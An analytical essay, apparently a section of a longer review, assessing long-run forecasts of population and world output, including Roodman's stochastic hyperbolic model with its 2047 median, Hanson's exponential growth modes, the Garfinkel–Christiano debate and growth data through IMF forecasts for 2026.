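The forecast in Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* already looks doubtful. It predicts a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030, but the United Nations estimate had reached about 8.3 billion by October 2026. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, so the comparison isn't exact, but population has probably passed the predicted maximum while still growing. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion according to Hart. In February 2026, Yakovenko's project page still described the peak as imminent.

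### What is left after the date moves

In 2026, the physicists Alessio Zaccone and Kostya Trachenko revisited the 1960 curve and described a possible population crash by 2064. Gizmodo's *The global population could crash by 2064, new model suggests* quotes Zaccone calling it an illustrative scenario and "not a forecast". The result depends heavily on one parameter. In IFLScience's *Seen reports that the global population is set to halve by 2064*, Zaccone explains that this parameter combines resources, technology, fertility, pandemics and geopolitics, and does not correspond to any single measurable quantity.

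Like Yakovenko's peak, the crash depends mainly on what the researchers put in place of the infinity, and a better fit to the centuries before 2000 wouldn't settle that choice. A refit can still be worth making if it adds a prediction that could fail, as Yakovenko's does. But he also writes that a delay of a decade or two beyond 2030 would be tiny on the scale of human history and would leave his main findings intact, which allows for a peak as late as 2050. If the peak came later still, he would be left with the claim that population growth will end this century. Demographers at the United Nations expect that too, and demographers usually build their projections from ages, regions and stages of development, without a hyperbola.

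## World output since 10,000 BCE as a random process

The 1960 curve failed because people began having fewer children. Growth in world output has slowed much less than population growth since then, so a curve fitted to output has had a better chance of continuing to fit the data. Roodman's model, the most careful attempt to fit such a curve, treats history as partly random.

Roodman posted a new version of the technical paper in May 2026, with a different abstract from the 2020 draft. The title page is still dated 15 June 2020, and the median date is still 2047. The data also still end in 2019, so the new version does not test the model against later years.

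### Why output, and why from 10,000 BCE

Roodman modeled gross world product (GWP) rather than population because he thinks economic output is a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. Output also suits a single-variable equation because an economy reinvests part of what it produces in the things that make it productive, whereas in an equation for population alone, people are the only input to making more people. The choice greatly affects the projected date. When Roodman fitted the same model to population, the median date at which population became infinite was 2175.

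He preferred to start in 10,000 BCE partly because earlier figures are even more conjectural. His other reason is that one equation with fixed constants probably can't cover the periods both before and after language emerged, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago. Before language, a better handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventors' descendants, but afterwards people could describe an invention to strangers.

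Roodman also extended the series back to 1 million BCE by adding three observations. In one version of the fitted model, the economy of a million years ago had a 98% chance of never taking off. Of 99 simulated histories, only one took off within 250,000 years. Humans may have been very lucky, and only a species with such luck would be around to study its economic growth. Or the model may leave out something substantial, as Roodman says it surely does.

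### How shocks enter the equation

The growth equation from the first section, g = s · y^B, gives the same growth rate whenever the economy is the same size. Roodman adds two terms. Over a very short interval dt, the proportional change in output is

dy/y = (s · y^B + δ) · dt + σ · y^(B/2) · dW

The constant δ is a rate of gain or loss that doesn't depend on the economy's size, such as the loss of old knowledge. In the last term, which is random, dW is a draw from a bell curve centred on zero, whose variance equals the length of the interval, and σ sets how large the shocks are. The power B/2 makes shocks larger in a larger economy. Roodman chose that power because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been.

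To simulate a history, a computer starts with output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, calculates growth over a short interval, adds a random draw, and repeats from the new level of output. With Roodman's estimates, the non-random part of growth at the start is about 1.6% per century. A typical random shock over a century is about 5% in either direction, so chance dominates early on and the economy shrinks in many centuries.

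The shocks also have lasting effects. Suppose a plague cuts output by 20%. If B is 0.55, the smaller economy then grows about 12% more slowly, so it falls further behind its earlier path, and nothing in the equation returns it to that path. An early invention makes the economy larger and so speeds up later growth. Roodman imagines a history in which someone invents the wheel a thousand years sooner and the breakthroughs snowball.

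Future growth in this model depends only on the economy's current size and random draws, not on how fast the economy has grown recently. This is important when the model is used to forecast a date.

### Fitting the model to the record

The model has four unknown constants: s, B, δ and σ. Roodman estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed history most probable. For example, GWP was about $78 billion in 1 CE and $88 billion in 200 CE. Given the figure for 1 CE, the model produces a probability distribution for output in 200 CE for any choice of constants. Roodman does the same for each step in the series to calculate the probability of the whole. The observations can be unevenly spaced because the equation describes growth over any length of time. He gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of the newest because they are so uncertain.

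To check the method, he generated artificial histories from the model with B set to 0.552 and tried to recover that value. His estimates were centred on the right answer, with a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the method Kremer had used for population. The check shows that the estimates are good if the equation is right, but it doesn't test the equation itself.

For the actual data, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The estimate of δ is close to zero and not statistically distinguishable from it.

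Roodman then ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these paths. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Roodman had chosen the constants to suit this same history and the paths differ enormously. In a smaller set of twenty, one path reached infinity by 3000 BCE and others still hadn't by 5000 CE. The median date for reaching infinity is 1527 CE, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. The real economy was still finite in 2019, so it took off somewhat later than the typical simulated one, but the gap is small compared with that standard error.

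Starting from actual output in 2019 greatly narrows the range. The median year for output to reach infinity becomes 2047, and the probability that it never does falls to about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable. On the smooth curve through the data, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from $74 trillion in 2019.

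### Predicting each date from earlier data only

The hindcast is a much harder test than the percentile comparison. Roodman repeated it for each data point from 1600 to 2019, each time leaving out the data from that point onward. This gave fourteen percentiles, one for each prediction. If the model were correct, they would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 100, and a high value would not change the chance that the next was high.

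Output in 1820 was at about the 95th percentile. One result that high among fourteen would be unremarkable, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included 1820. If the percentiles were independent, three consecutive values above the 90th would occur somewhere in a set of fourteen only about 1% of the time. From 1990 onward, four values in a row were low.

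Runs of errors in the same direction are informative because every prediction starts from the latest actual output. An unusually good century raises the starting point for the next prediction, so it shouldn't produce a second error in the same direction. When errors keep the same sign for a century, growth must depend on something lasting that the equation leaves out. For the nineteenth century, that might be new institutions, new sources of energy or a new way of doing research. The model contains only output, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

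It would also be hard to fix the model by changing its constants. Raising the growth rate would help with the nineteenth century but make the recent errors worse, and lowering it would do the reverse. Roodman found the same problem in the version fitted to all the data. The percentiles fall at every step from 1960, and a formal test rejects the independence of successive errors. The percentiles pass another test, of whether they are evenly spread, but he notes this may only be because there are so few observations.

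The recent period matters more for forecasting because the forecast starts where that period ends. The model has lately predicted too much growth, and growth would have to rise steeply from here for output to reach infinity in 2047, as the model projects.

### Why the model gives 2047 when a simple calculation gives 2060

Readers can check the date by hand. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, from $36.8 trillion to $73.6 trillion. If B is 0.55, each doubling takes 2^(−0.55), or about 0.68, times as long as the one before. The next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that about 9, then 6, then 4. All the remaining doublings together would take about 41 years, so GWP would become infinite in 2060.

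The fitted median is thirteen years earlier because growth today, in the model, depends on the economy's size and not on how fast it has actually been growing. The table applies Roodman's estimates to his own GWP series. The middle column shows the equation's growth rate, excluding shocks, for the economy's size at the start of each period.

| Period | Equation's growth per year | Actual growth per year |
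|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 2019 | 7.1% | 2.9% |

In the 1950s the world economy grew far faster than the equation implies. The economy has since become almost fourteen times as large, so the growth rate implied by the equation has quadrupled, while the actual rate has fallen. By 2019 the implied rate was more than twice the actual rate.

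The time left until output reaches infinity is 1/(B·g). A growth rate of 7.1% gives about 26 years, or 2045. Random shocks slow the typical path a little, because a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves an economy smaller than it started, and this accounts for the two extra years to 2047. With the actual 2019 growth rate of 2.9%, the formula gives about 2082. The dates 2047, 2060 and 2082 all come from the same B and the same final level of output, and differ only in the assumed current growth rate.

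### What the sixteen years either side leave out

Roodman gives the median date a margin of 16 years either way, about twice its standard error. This margin reflects how precisely the data determine the median, and individual simulated futures vary more widely. Both the margin and the spread of simulated futures depend on the equation having the right form.

His other fits give some idea of how much this matters. He fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series, with and without the data before 10,000 BCE, and with figures for every year or every tenth year after 1950.

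| Series begins | Data after 1950 | B | Median date for infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | annual | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | annual | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last row. In annual figures, a good year tends to precede a worse one, and he thinks these short-term swings bias the estimate of B downward. The argument is reasonable, and the fits with annual data also do worse on his statistical tests. But using every year's figure since 1950 moves the date from 2047 to 2073, which is outside the stated margin.

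The model's median date for infinite output has also moved later as new data came in. With the same preferred series cut off in 2000, the median was 2031, which was then 31 years away. In 2019, it was still 28 years away. With De Long's output estimates and the 2000 cut-off, the median was 2022, a year that has now passed.

The 1 in 10^69 figure is the chance that output never becomes infinite if the equation holds forever. Even a 1% chance that growth will follow some other rule would be a vastly larger reason to doubt that output will become infinite.

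### Why Davidson discounts the date

Infinite output is hard to interpret as a forecast, so Davidson used the model to estimate when growth would first reach 30% a year. The median estimate is 2043, with an 80% chance that the date falls between 2034 and 2065. Taken literally, this means even odds of explosive growth within about two decades of his 2021 report.

Curves of this kind give such near dates because growth has taken less and less time to rise tenfold. In Roodman's data, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 CE and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a third might take only decades. Davidson thinks that, given this pattern, no one should dismiss 30% growth merely because it has never happened, a reason someone in 1750 could have given for dismissing 3% growth.

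His main objection to the date is that Roodman's equation is a simplified version of models that depend on the feedback between population and technology described in the first section. He thinks this feedback broke down in rich countries around 1880, when birth rates began to fall. On this view, slow growth in recent decades is to be expected, and the equation can't be trusted again unless something, such as advanced AI, restores the feedback, so the date for AI has to come from another forecast.

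This explanation fits the timing of the slowdown well, but it is less certain that the same feedback explains the earlier acceleration. Davidson sees the model's difficulty accounting for the industrial revolution as evidence that other changes mattered too.

A second objection, which doesn't depend on any theory, is that the model starts from growth of about 7%, when the true figure is around half that, as the table of growth rates shows. The model therefore skips the slowest part of the acceleration. With B at 0.55, growth takes about 26 years to rise from 3.5% to 7%, and another 26 to go from 7% to infinity. Davidson built a version that keeps the tendency to accelerate but starts from 3.5%, the average over the previous twenty years, and it predicts explosive growth about 40 years later than the original. He gives it more weight than Roodman's version, even as a pure outside view.

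He also refitted the original model to shorter histories, with starting dates from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE. Every version predicted explosive growth eventually, but the predicted date moved later as the starting date did, because the recent slowdown made up more of the record. The chance of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% only when the data began in 1300 or earlier. Dropping old data loses information, as Davidson says, but the oldest figures are also the least reliable.

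Davidson gave explosive growth about a 30% chance by 2100. That is high by most economists' standards, but it rests mainly on what AI might do to growth and only secondarily on the historical growth curve.

### Instability without a date

Roodman treats the model's predictions of infinite output as "stimulants to our imaginations" and doesn't present 2047 as a date to plan around. He takes the model's main lesson to be that the human economy is unstable. When growth depends on size, small differences get bigger over time, so output might spike, collapse, or do one and then the other. He also argues that the equation has a basis in theory as well as fitting the data, because it is a special case of standard growth models with several inputs.

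The claim of instability has better support than the date. B is clearly positive in all four fits, and Roodman's tests firmly reject a constant rate of growth over the whole period. But constant growth over twelve thousand years is easy to reject, since the economy clearly grows faster now than it did in the Stone Age. The tests don't compare his equation with one in which the growth rate rose and then levelled off. Instability is also hard to refute, because a boom, a collapse or a mixture of the two would count as confirmation, and only a long period of steady growth would count against it.

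The world may already be in such a period. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can tell whether the present one is permanent or a pause lasting a century or so. That is fair, and the years from 1960 to 2019 are a small part of the record. But they have the best data and by far the largest economies in the series, so if larger economies grow faster, the effect should be easiest to see there. Output grew almost ninefold over those years, yet its growth rate fell.

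## Growth eras: a few jumps or one smooth curve

The slow growth since 1960 is an anomaly if a single equation governs growth, but not if history consists of a few long eras, each with its own roughly constant growth rate. Economic historians often describe the past this way, as foraging, then farming, then industry. The economist Robin Hanson turned that description into a model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until the end of 2000). He fitted two million years of world output as a combination of growth modes, meaning long eras in which output grows exponentially.

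### Three modes and a formula for joining them

Exponential growth can produce a jump. If a saver has $1,000 in an account that pays 1% a year and $1 in another that pays 10%, the total grows at barely more than 1% a year for the first few decades. After about 80 years the 10% account overtakes the other, and the total's growth rate then climbs towards 10%, although neither account's rate has changed.

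Hanson did the same with De Long's output estimates. He replaced Deevey's population estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE with newer ones of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. A sum of four exponentials fitted the resulting 54 data points with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

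The four modes doubled every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson could not match the 58-year mode to any era, and thought the fit needed it only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. He therefore tried another way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. In general, the growth rate of output is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). When a is large, nearly all the weight shifts to the new mode soon after y overtakes x. When a is close to zero, the weight shifts slowly even if y is growing much faster than x.

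Three modes joined in this way had an average error of 1.7%, and Hanson preferred this version.

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | 7.6 |
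| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The estimate of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. With these values, farming's weight rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three of its doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, or nearly seventy of its doubling times. In Hanson's explanation, farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better tools.

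The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, which would require growth of almost 12% a year. In Hanson's preferred version of the model, the economy is only halfway through a very long transition to that rate, with growth of nearly 6% a year in 2020. So although he built the model from constant growth rates, this version, like the hyperbola, implies that growth should be speeding up now.

### From two jumps to a doubling time of two weeks

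To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would resemble earlier ones in how much faster it grew than the one before and how much the economy grew before it arrived. Each past mode then supplies one sample value. Dividing industry's 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

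The precision is misleading. One of the three speed-ups starts from the brain size of the largest animals, which Hanson estimated from fossils and treated as the growth mode before hunting. The other two, the only jumps in the economic record, aren't independent because both depend on the estimated doubling time for farming. If the true time were longer, the first jump would be smaller and the second larger. The plain sum of four exponentials fits almost as well as the preferred version, but its sample values for the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years.

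Hanson's estimate also depends on using 6.3 years as industry's doubling time. World output's latest doubling took nineteen years. With that figure instead, the same method gives a next mode that doubles every one to five months, which would still be extraordinarily fast but is several times slower than Hanson's estimate.

The dates vary even more. Hanson obtained them by asking when the industrial mode would have lasted as many doublings as an earlier one.

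| Version and assumption | Sample dates for the next transition |
|---|---|
| Plain sum, same growth in output as an earlier mode | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 |
| Preferred version, same growth in output | 1976, 1996, 2072 |
| Preferred version, same number of doublings while the mode is largest | 2067, 2075, 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed when Hanson published them, so they were never forecasts. They show that the industrial era has outlasted some of the eras he compared it with. The earliest date that can still prove right or wrong is 2032.

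Hanson also simulated a new mode that doubled every 2.3 weeks and joined the old economy as gradually as industry did. If it first became noticeable in 2041, it would raise that year's growth rate by only 6%, for instance from 3% to 3.2%. The year before, the effect would have been less than a tenth as large. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

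Hanson's forecast changed considerably between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, dated June 1998, Hanson (1998) wrote that a new growth mode might arrive within about fifty years and double every one month to four years. In April 2000, he wrote that a mode doubling in weeks was likely within a century, which he called "a fantastic and radical prediction". In May 2000, he wrote that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. By December 2000, he had changed this to "could see", and he wrote in the abstract that the record "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days. No new transition had happened in those two and a half years, so most of the change in the forecast came from changes to the model and to the estimates for prehistory.

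### How the model has done

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting how much output would grow by 2000. The plain sum predicted a 35-fold increase and the preferred version a 22-fold increase, while output in his data grew 37-fold. The preferred version did worse because, without twentieth-century data, it put industry's takeover at about 2060 instead of 2020. It still estimated almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, and Hanson concluded that the model is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

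The plain sum came close, which is a real success for a century-long forecast, but the result depends partly on the choice of data. De Long's preferred series adds an allowance for the growing variety of goods. AI Impacts left that allowance out of its own analysis, and Maddison's figures, which also lack it, show output growing only about nineteenfold over the century. The 37-fold figure is therefore less reliable than it sounds, although it is fair to judge the model on the series it was fitted to.

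World output since 2000 provides a test on data Hanson did not have. From 2000 to 2019, the plain sum implies growth of about 2.4-fold and Hanson's preferred version about 2.7-fold. Output only doubled, according to Open Philanthropy's figures. Adding an allowance for variety at the twentieth century's rate would raise the actual figure to about 2.3-fold, close to the plain sum but well below the preferred version.

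Neither test checks the forecast of a new mode, because industry was well under way by 1900. A more relevant test would start around 1700 and use only the hunting and farming rows of the table. A forecaster who expected farming to last for as many doublings as hunting would have put its end around the year 3200, and if they also expected the next speed-up to match the last one, they would have predicted an economy that doubled every 3.7 years. They would have been right that much faster growth was coming, but more than a thousand years late. Their predicted doubling time would also have been about a quarter of the shortest the world economy has had since.

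Hanson later proposed his own tests in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. One is whether, within a century or so, the economy switches over about five years to doubling every month or faster. He also argued that, if the model is right, the change from foraging to farming should have been as smooth as the change from farming to industry, with growth speeding up gradually from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago. He saw support for this in newer archaeological finds, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a settlement in Jordan that resembled a farming village but predated farming by thousands of years. Many researchers had previously believed that modern behaviour emerged in a sudden burst around 50,000 years ago.

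The finds fit this prediction, but the model he published in 2000 doesn't imply it. In that model, the change to farming is sharp, and farming barely affects growth until a few thousand years before 4856 BCE. Gradual change over 100,000 years also fits a smoothly accelerating curve at least as well as it fits a sequence of modes.

### Why the smooth curve looks so straight

The smooth curve looks convincing on Roodman's best-known graph, which plots output against the number of years before 2047. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent tenfold changes. On these axes the record lies close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions become what Open Philanthropy calls "gentle ripples".

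The line is straight because, in the solution to the growth equation, output is proportional to (t* − t)^(−1/B), where t* − t is the time left until output becomes infinite. Roodman points out that taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with a steepness of 1/B. For B of 0.55 that is about 1.8, so output rises roughly sixtyfold each time the remaining time falls to a tenth. The line never reaches 2047 because that date is infinitely far to the right on the logarithmic time axis.

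On such axes, the 9,000 years before 1047 CE take up the same width as the next 900 years, or as the 90 years from 1947 to 2037. Any history in which most of the growth came recently will look much straighter on them than on an ordinary timeline. The vertical scale also makes the line look straighter, because it covers so large a rise in output that an estimate wrong by a factor of two moves a point by only about 6% of the graph's height. The date 2047 comes from fitting the model to the same data, and a much later date would bend the line.

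At any date, the steepness of the plotted record equals the growth rate multiplied by the years left until 2047. The record follows the line only if that product stays near 1.8. In the 1950s, when growth was 4.6% and about 92 years remained, it was above 4. In 2019, with growth of 2.9% and 28 years left, it was 0.8. The record therefore crosses the line too steeply and then flattens. This slowdown is easy to overlook on a graph of size, as it is with the population totals after 1960.

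Stepwise growth looks only slightly different on these axes. The curve flattens toward the reference date while the growth rate is constant, then steepens when growth jumps to a faster mode, producing a series of waves around a rising line. Deevey plotted population this way in 1960 and saw three waves, which he attributed to toolmaking, farming and industry. Hanson used similar axes, with 2050 as his reference date, to present his growth modes.

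Hanson's steps even climb at a hyperbolic pace. In his table, output grew nearly 500-fold while hunting dominated, and the growth rate then rose about 250-fold. Output grew about 200-fold under farming, and the growth rate then rose about 140-fold. A smooth growth equation with a B of around 0.9 would produce the same increases. A series of jumps and a smooth curve therefore both predict a straight line through a few waves, so we can't tell them apart from the graph.

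Plotting the growth rate against the size of the economy is more revealing and needs no reference date. Hanson also drew such a graph and thought it looked like a noisy staircase. AI Impacts plotted doubling time against size and saw a fairly steady trend towards faster growth, but the economy fell well behind that trend during the twentieth century.

### Was the industrial revolution a one-off step?

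In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel calls Hanson's exponentials the neatest alternative to a smooth hyperbolic curve, but thinks it more likely that growth within each earlier era was irregular and roughly capped. In his account, the industrial revolution then raised growth to a higher level by removing a barrier or starting a new feedback loop, and such a jump may have happened only once.

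Garfinkel's main argument is that a curve fitted to the whole period can suggest a trend of accelerating growth when there was only a single step. Suppose there was no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards. A researcher who fits the growth equation to the whole period will find that B is clearly above 0, even though growth accelerated only once. To distinguish a trend from a step, researchers have to look at the period before the step. When Garfinkel started in 10,000 BCE and added McEvedy and Jones's population figures one at a time, B did not become significantly positive until about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight made this happen earlier, but mostly because of the data point for 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

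He also relies on history that the curves leave out. The key inventions came overwhelmingly from Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people, saw little technical progress in the same period. If population drove the acceleration, it would be odd for it to start in Britain. Farming societies also got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, and coal removed that limit. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running.

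Christiano objected that a model with several exponentials should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has many more constants to adjust. Each of Hanson's versions has eight, while a hyperbola has three. Christiano also saw no reason to consider sudden jumps more likely in advance than noisy but continuous acceleration. In his view, people take the jumps seriously because of a traditional story about two revolutions, and that story rests on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts in the population figures. He did find a jump plausible for the start of farming, when people began to grow more food than they found. He was less impressed by a list of seven ways in which industrial societies differ from farming ones, because those changes would produce gradual growth unless something made them all happen together.

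Hanson's five extra constants can't by themselves explain why his error was so much smaller than the hyperbola's. If the errors at the 54 data points were independent, the extra constants would account for only a small part of the gap. A better defence of smooth growth is that Hanson compared his modes with a single curve with no randomness, whereas the lasting shocks in Roodman's model can keep output far from any smooth curve for centuries. Christiano thought the fair comparison was between Hanson's modes and Roodman's model. He expected Roodman's model to do better on the Chinese population data, but did not report having run the comparison.

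Garfinkel accepted Roodman's points that any positive B matters and that a modeller must specify the errors. He admitted that he had never said what would count as confirming hyperbolic growth, and proposed as a standard that B should not be significantly below 0.5 for 5000 BCE to 1700 CE. His own estimate up to 1700 is borderline, since its range ends at about 0.5. The point about errors also applies to Hanson, who described his main errors as fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Errors that last that long aren't independent, so Hanson's 1.7% doesn't measure how probable the model is.

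Roodman also objected that Hanson's modes have no theory behind them. Taken literally, the model implies that the seeds of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago and have been growing ever since. Hanson offered a partial answer: a new mode might be impossible until the economy reached a certain size, or larger economies might have more chances to discover one. But the fitted formula includes neither idea. Garfinkel pointed out that economists have written formal models in which the growth rate moves from one level to another, for instance when an industrial sector overtakes farming, though he didn't endorse any in particular.

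Christiano also argued that three exponentials fit growth terribly after 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel replied that a step spread over several centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials. He added that potatoes and maize from the Americas had raised populations across Europe and Asia, a lucky event that was little evidence about the underlying trend. As for China, Christiano thought a lag of a few centuries was well within the noise of a smooth model. That reply is consistent, but a model with so much noise is compatible with almost any account of why the Industrial Revolution happened where and when it did.

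Another commenter noticed that part of the disagreement comes from how Garfinkel and Christiano count evidence. Garfinkel's regressions mostly treated each stretch of time alike. Christiano expected growth to speed up once every few doublings, so he could learn little from ten thousand years with few doublings. His way of counting creates a problem for the smooth view, because it gives heavy weight to the years since 1960, which had three doublings and no lasting acceleration. Christiano granted that recent decades make stagnation more likely.

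The evidence only partly supports either picture. Roodman's own hindcast showed that nineteenth-century growth was faster than his equation could explain, which favours some kind of break. But Hanson could fit that break only by spreading it over four centuries and assuming that it isn't finished. The best-measured part of the record looks like a long acceleration that levelled off around the middle of the twentieth century, and Garfinkel's single drawn-out step describes that well. Deciding whether this was the latest of several steps or part of a trend that has paused depends mostly on data from the millennia before 1500, which are the least reliable.

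### What each picture implies for the future

If the smooth view is right, growth should already be well above its present rate and should keep rising until something outside the equation stops it. Every further decade of 3% growth is therefore evidence against it. The same decade provides little evidence about whether another jump is coming on the stepwise view, which predicts constant growth between jumps. The stepwise view therefore fits present growth better but is harder to test.

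A history of a few jumps, rather than one smooth curve, doesn't make fast growth unlikely. Garfinkel, the chief sceptic of the smooth curve, reasoned that if the growth rate has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate probabilities from short records, gives three in four, since both eras that have ended gave way to faster growth. Neither estimate specifies when the jump would happen, so one in the year 4000 would count. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, Tamay Besiroglu cites the same two accelerations as a precedent for a third. Two cases show that such jumps are possible but are too few to establish how often they happen.

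A third jump may also never happen. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all the accelerations are in the past. One commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that the world has a limited stock of transformative inventions and made most of them in the past two centuries, in which case growth will fall back towards zero. The economic historian Anton Howes added that every individual improvement eventually stops contributing much to growth. Once every farm has a tractor, tractors can't raise output much further, so growth continues only if new improvements keep arriving.

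If jumps kept coming at Hanson's pace, they would lead back to a singularity. Eight doublings of two weeks each take sixteen weeks. A mode 150 times faster would complete its eight doublings in less than a day, and the next would take minutes, so infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time. Roodman makes this point to show that a model built from exponentials can produce faster-than-exponential growth. Hanson didn't expect an endless series, and thought that even a mode doubling every two years would reach physical limits within decades.

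Karnofsky considered how much of the case for an AI-driven transition depends on this dispute in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. If the smooth curve were wrong, Roodman's projection would need replacing. Karnofsky thought Hanson's was a reasonable best guess, though there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. The theoretical argument that AI could restart accelerating growth would lose some historical support but otherwise stand. Either picture also answers the objection that transformative AI would break a pattern of constant growth, because both include large changes in the growth rate. This last point seems right, though it needs only the fact that growth rates have changed before.

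The two pictures also imply different warning signs. If growth accelerates smoothly, the growth rate of the whole economy should rise for decades beforehand, whereas a jump should first appear as a small sector growing much faster than everything around it. Hanson suggested science as the forerunner of industry, since the number of scientific journals had been doubling about every fifteen years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. In 2000 he saw computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years, as a possible successor, and thought that computers might come to replace most human labour. In Christiano's sketch, an automated sector that doubles every year or two adds about five percentage points to annual growth once it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about ten points a year or two later.

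## What the well-measured economic series of the last 150 years show

The dispute over whether growth was smooth or came in jumps concerns millennia with few records. The evidence is much better from about 1870, because industrial countries took regular censuses and published figures on production, trade and wages. These figures show very little acceleration at the economic frontier, meaning the countries with the most advanced technology. Davidson describes growth in frontier output per person as constant for 150 years.

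### Output per person in the leading economies

The table gives average yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP) per person, calculated from Maddison's estimates.

| Period | United States | Britain | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 1973–2008 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

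Someone in 1913 who assumed that American growth would continue at the rate of the previous 43 years would have predicted the 2008 level to within about 6%, without foreseeing two world wars, the Depression or the computer. None of the hyperbolic curves has been as accurate over as long a period. But the same method would have put Britain at little more than half its actual level, so the American result was partly luck.

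Germany and Japan grew very fast after 1950 because they were rebuilding and could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere. Once they had nearly caught up, they slowed to about the American rate.

American productivity has grown less steadily than income per person. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, so it rises when people find better ways of using the same inputs. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, plotted its growth by decade from 1890. Growth rose to a peak in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970, averaging 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014. Income per person held up better partly because a growing share of Americans, especially women, took paid jobs, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

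### World growth by decade

World output accelerated for longer than American output per person did, but it too stopped accelerating around the 1960s. The output figures below come from Roodman's series and the population figures from the United Nations.

| Decade | World output | Population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 4.6% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 1960s | 5.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 1970s | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
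| 1980s | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 1990s | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2000s | 3.9% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 2010s | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

Slower population growth accounts for about half of the fall in output growth between the 1960s and the 2010s. The recovery after 2000 came largely from China and India, which were catching up as Japan had done.

The underlying trend may be weaker than these figures suggest. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) estimates that potential growth, the fastest rate the world economy can sustain without raising inflation, fell from 3.6% a year in the 2000s to 2.8% in the 2010s, and projects about 2.2% for the 2020s. Slower productivity growth explains more than 40% of the decline.

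### Growth in 2025 and 2026, and how much of it comes from AI

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and expects 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). It expects the United States to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. War in the Middle East has disrupted oil shipments, which the IMF estimates will take about 0.3 percentage points off world growth in 2026 (Xinhua, 2026, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*). Even without the war, world growth would be close to its average for the 2010s.

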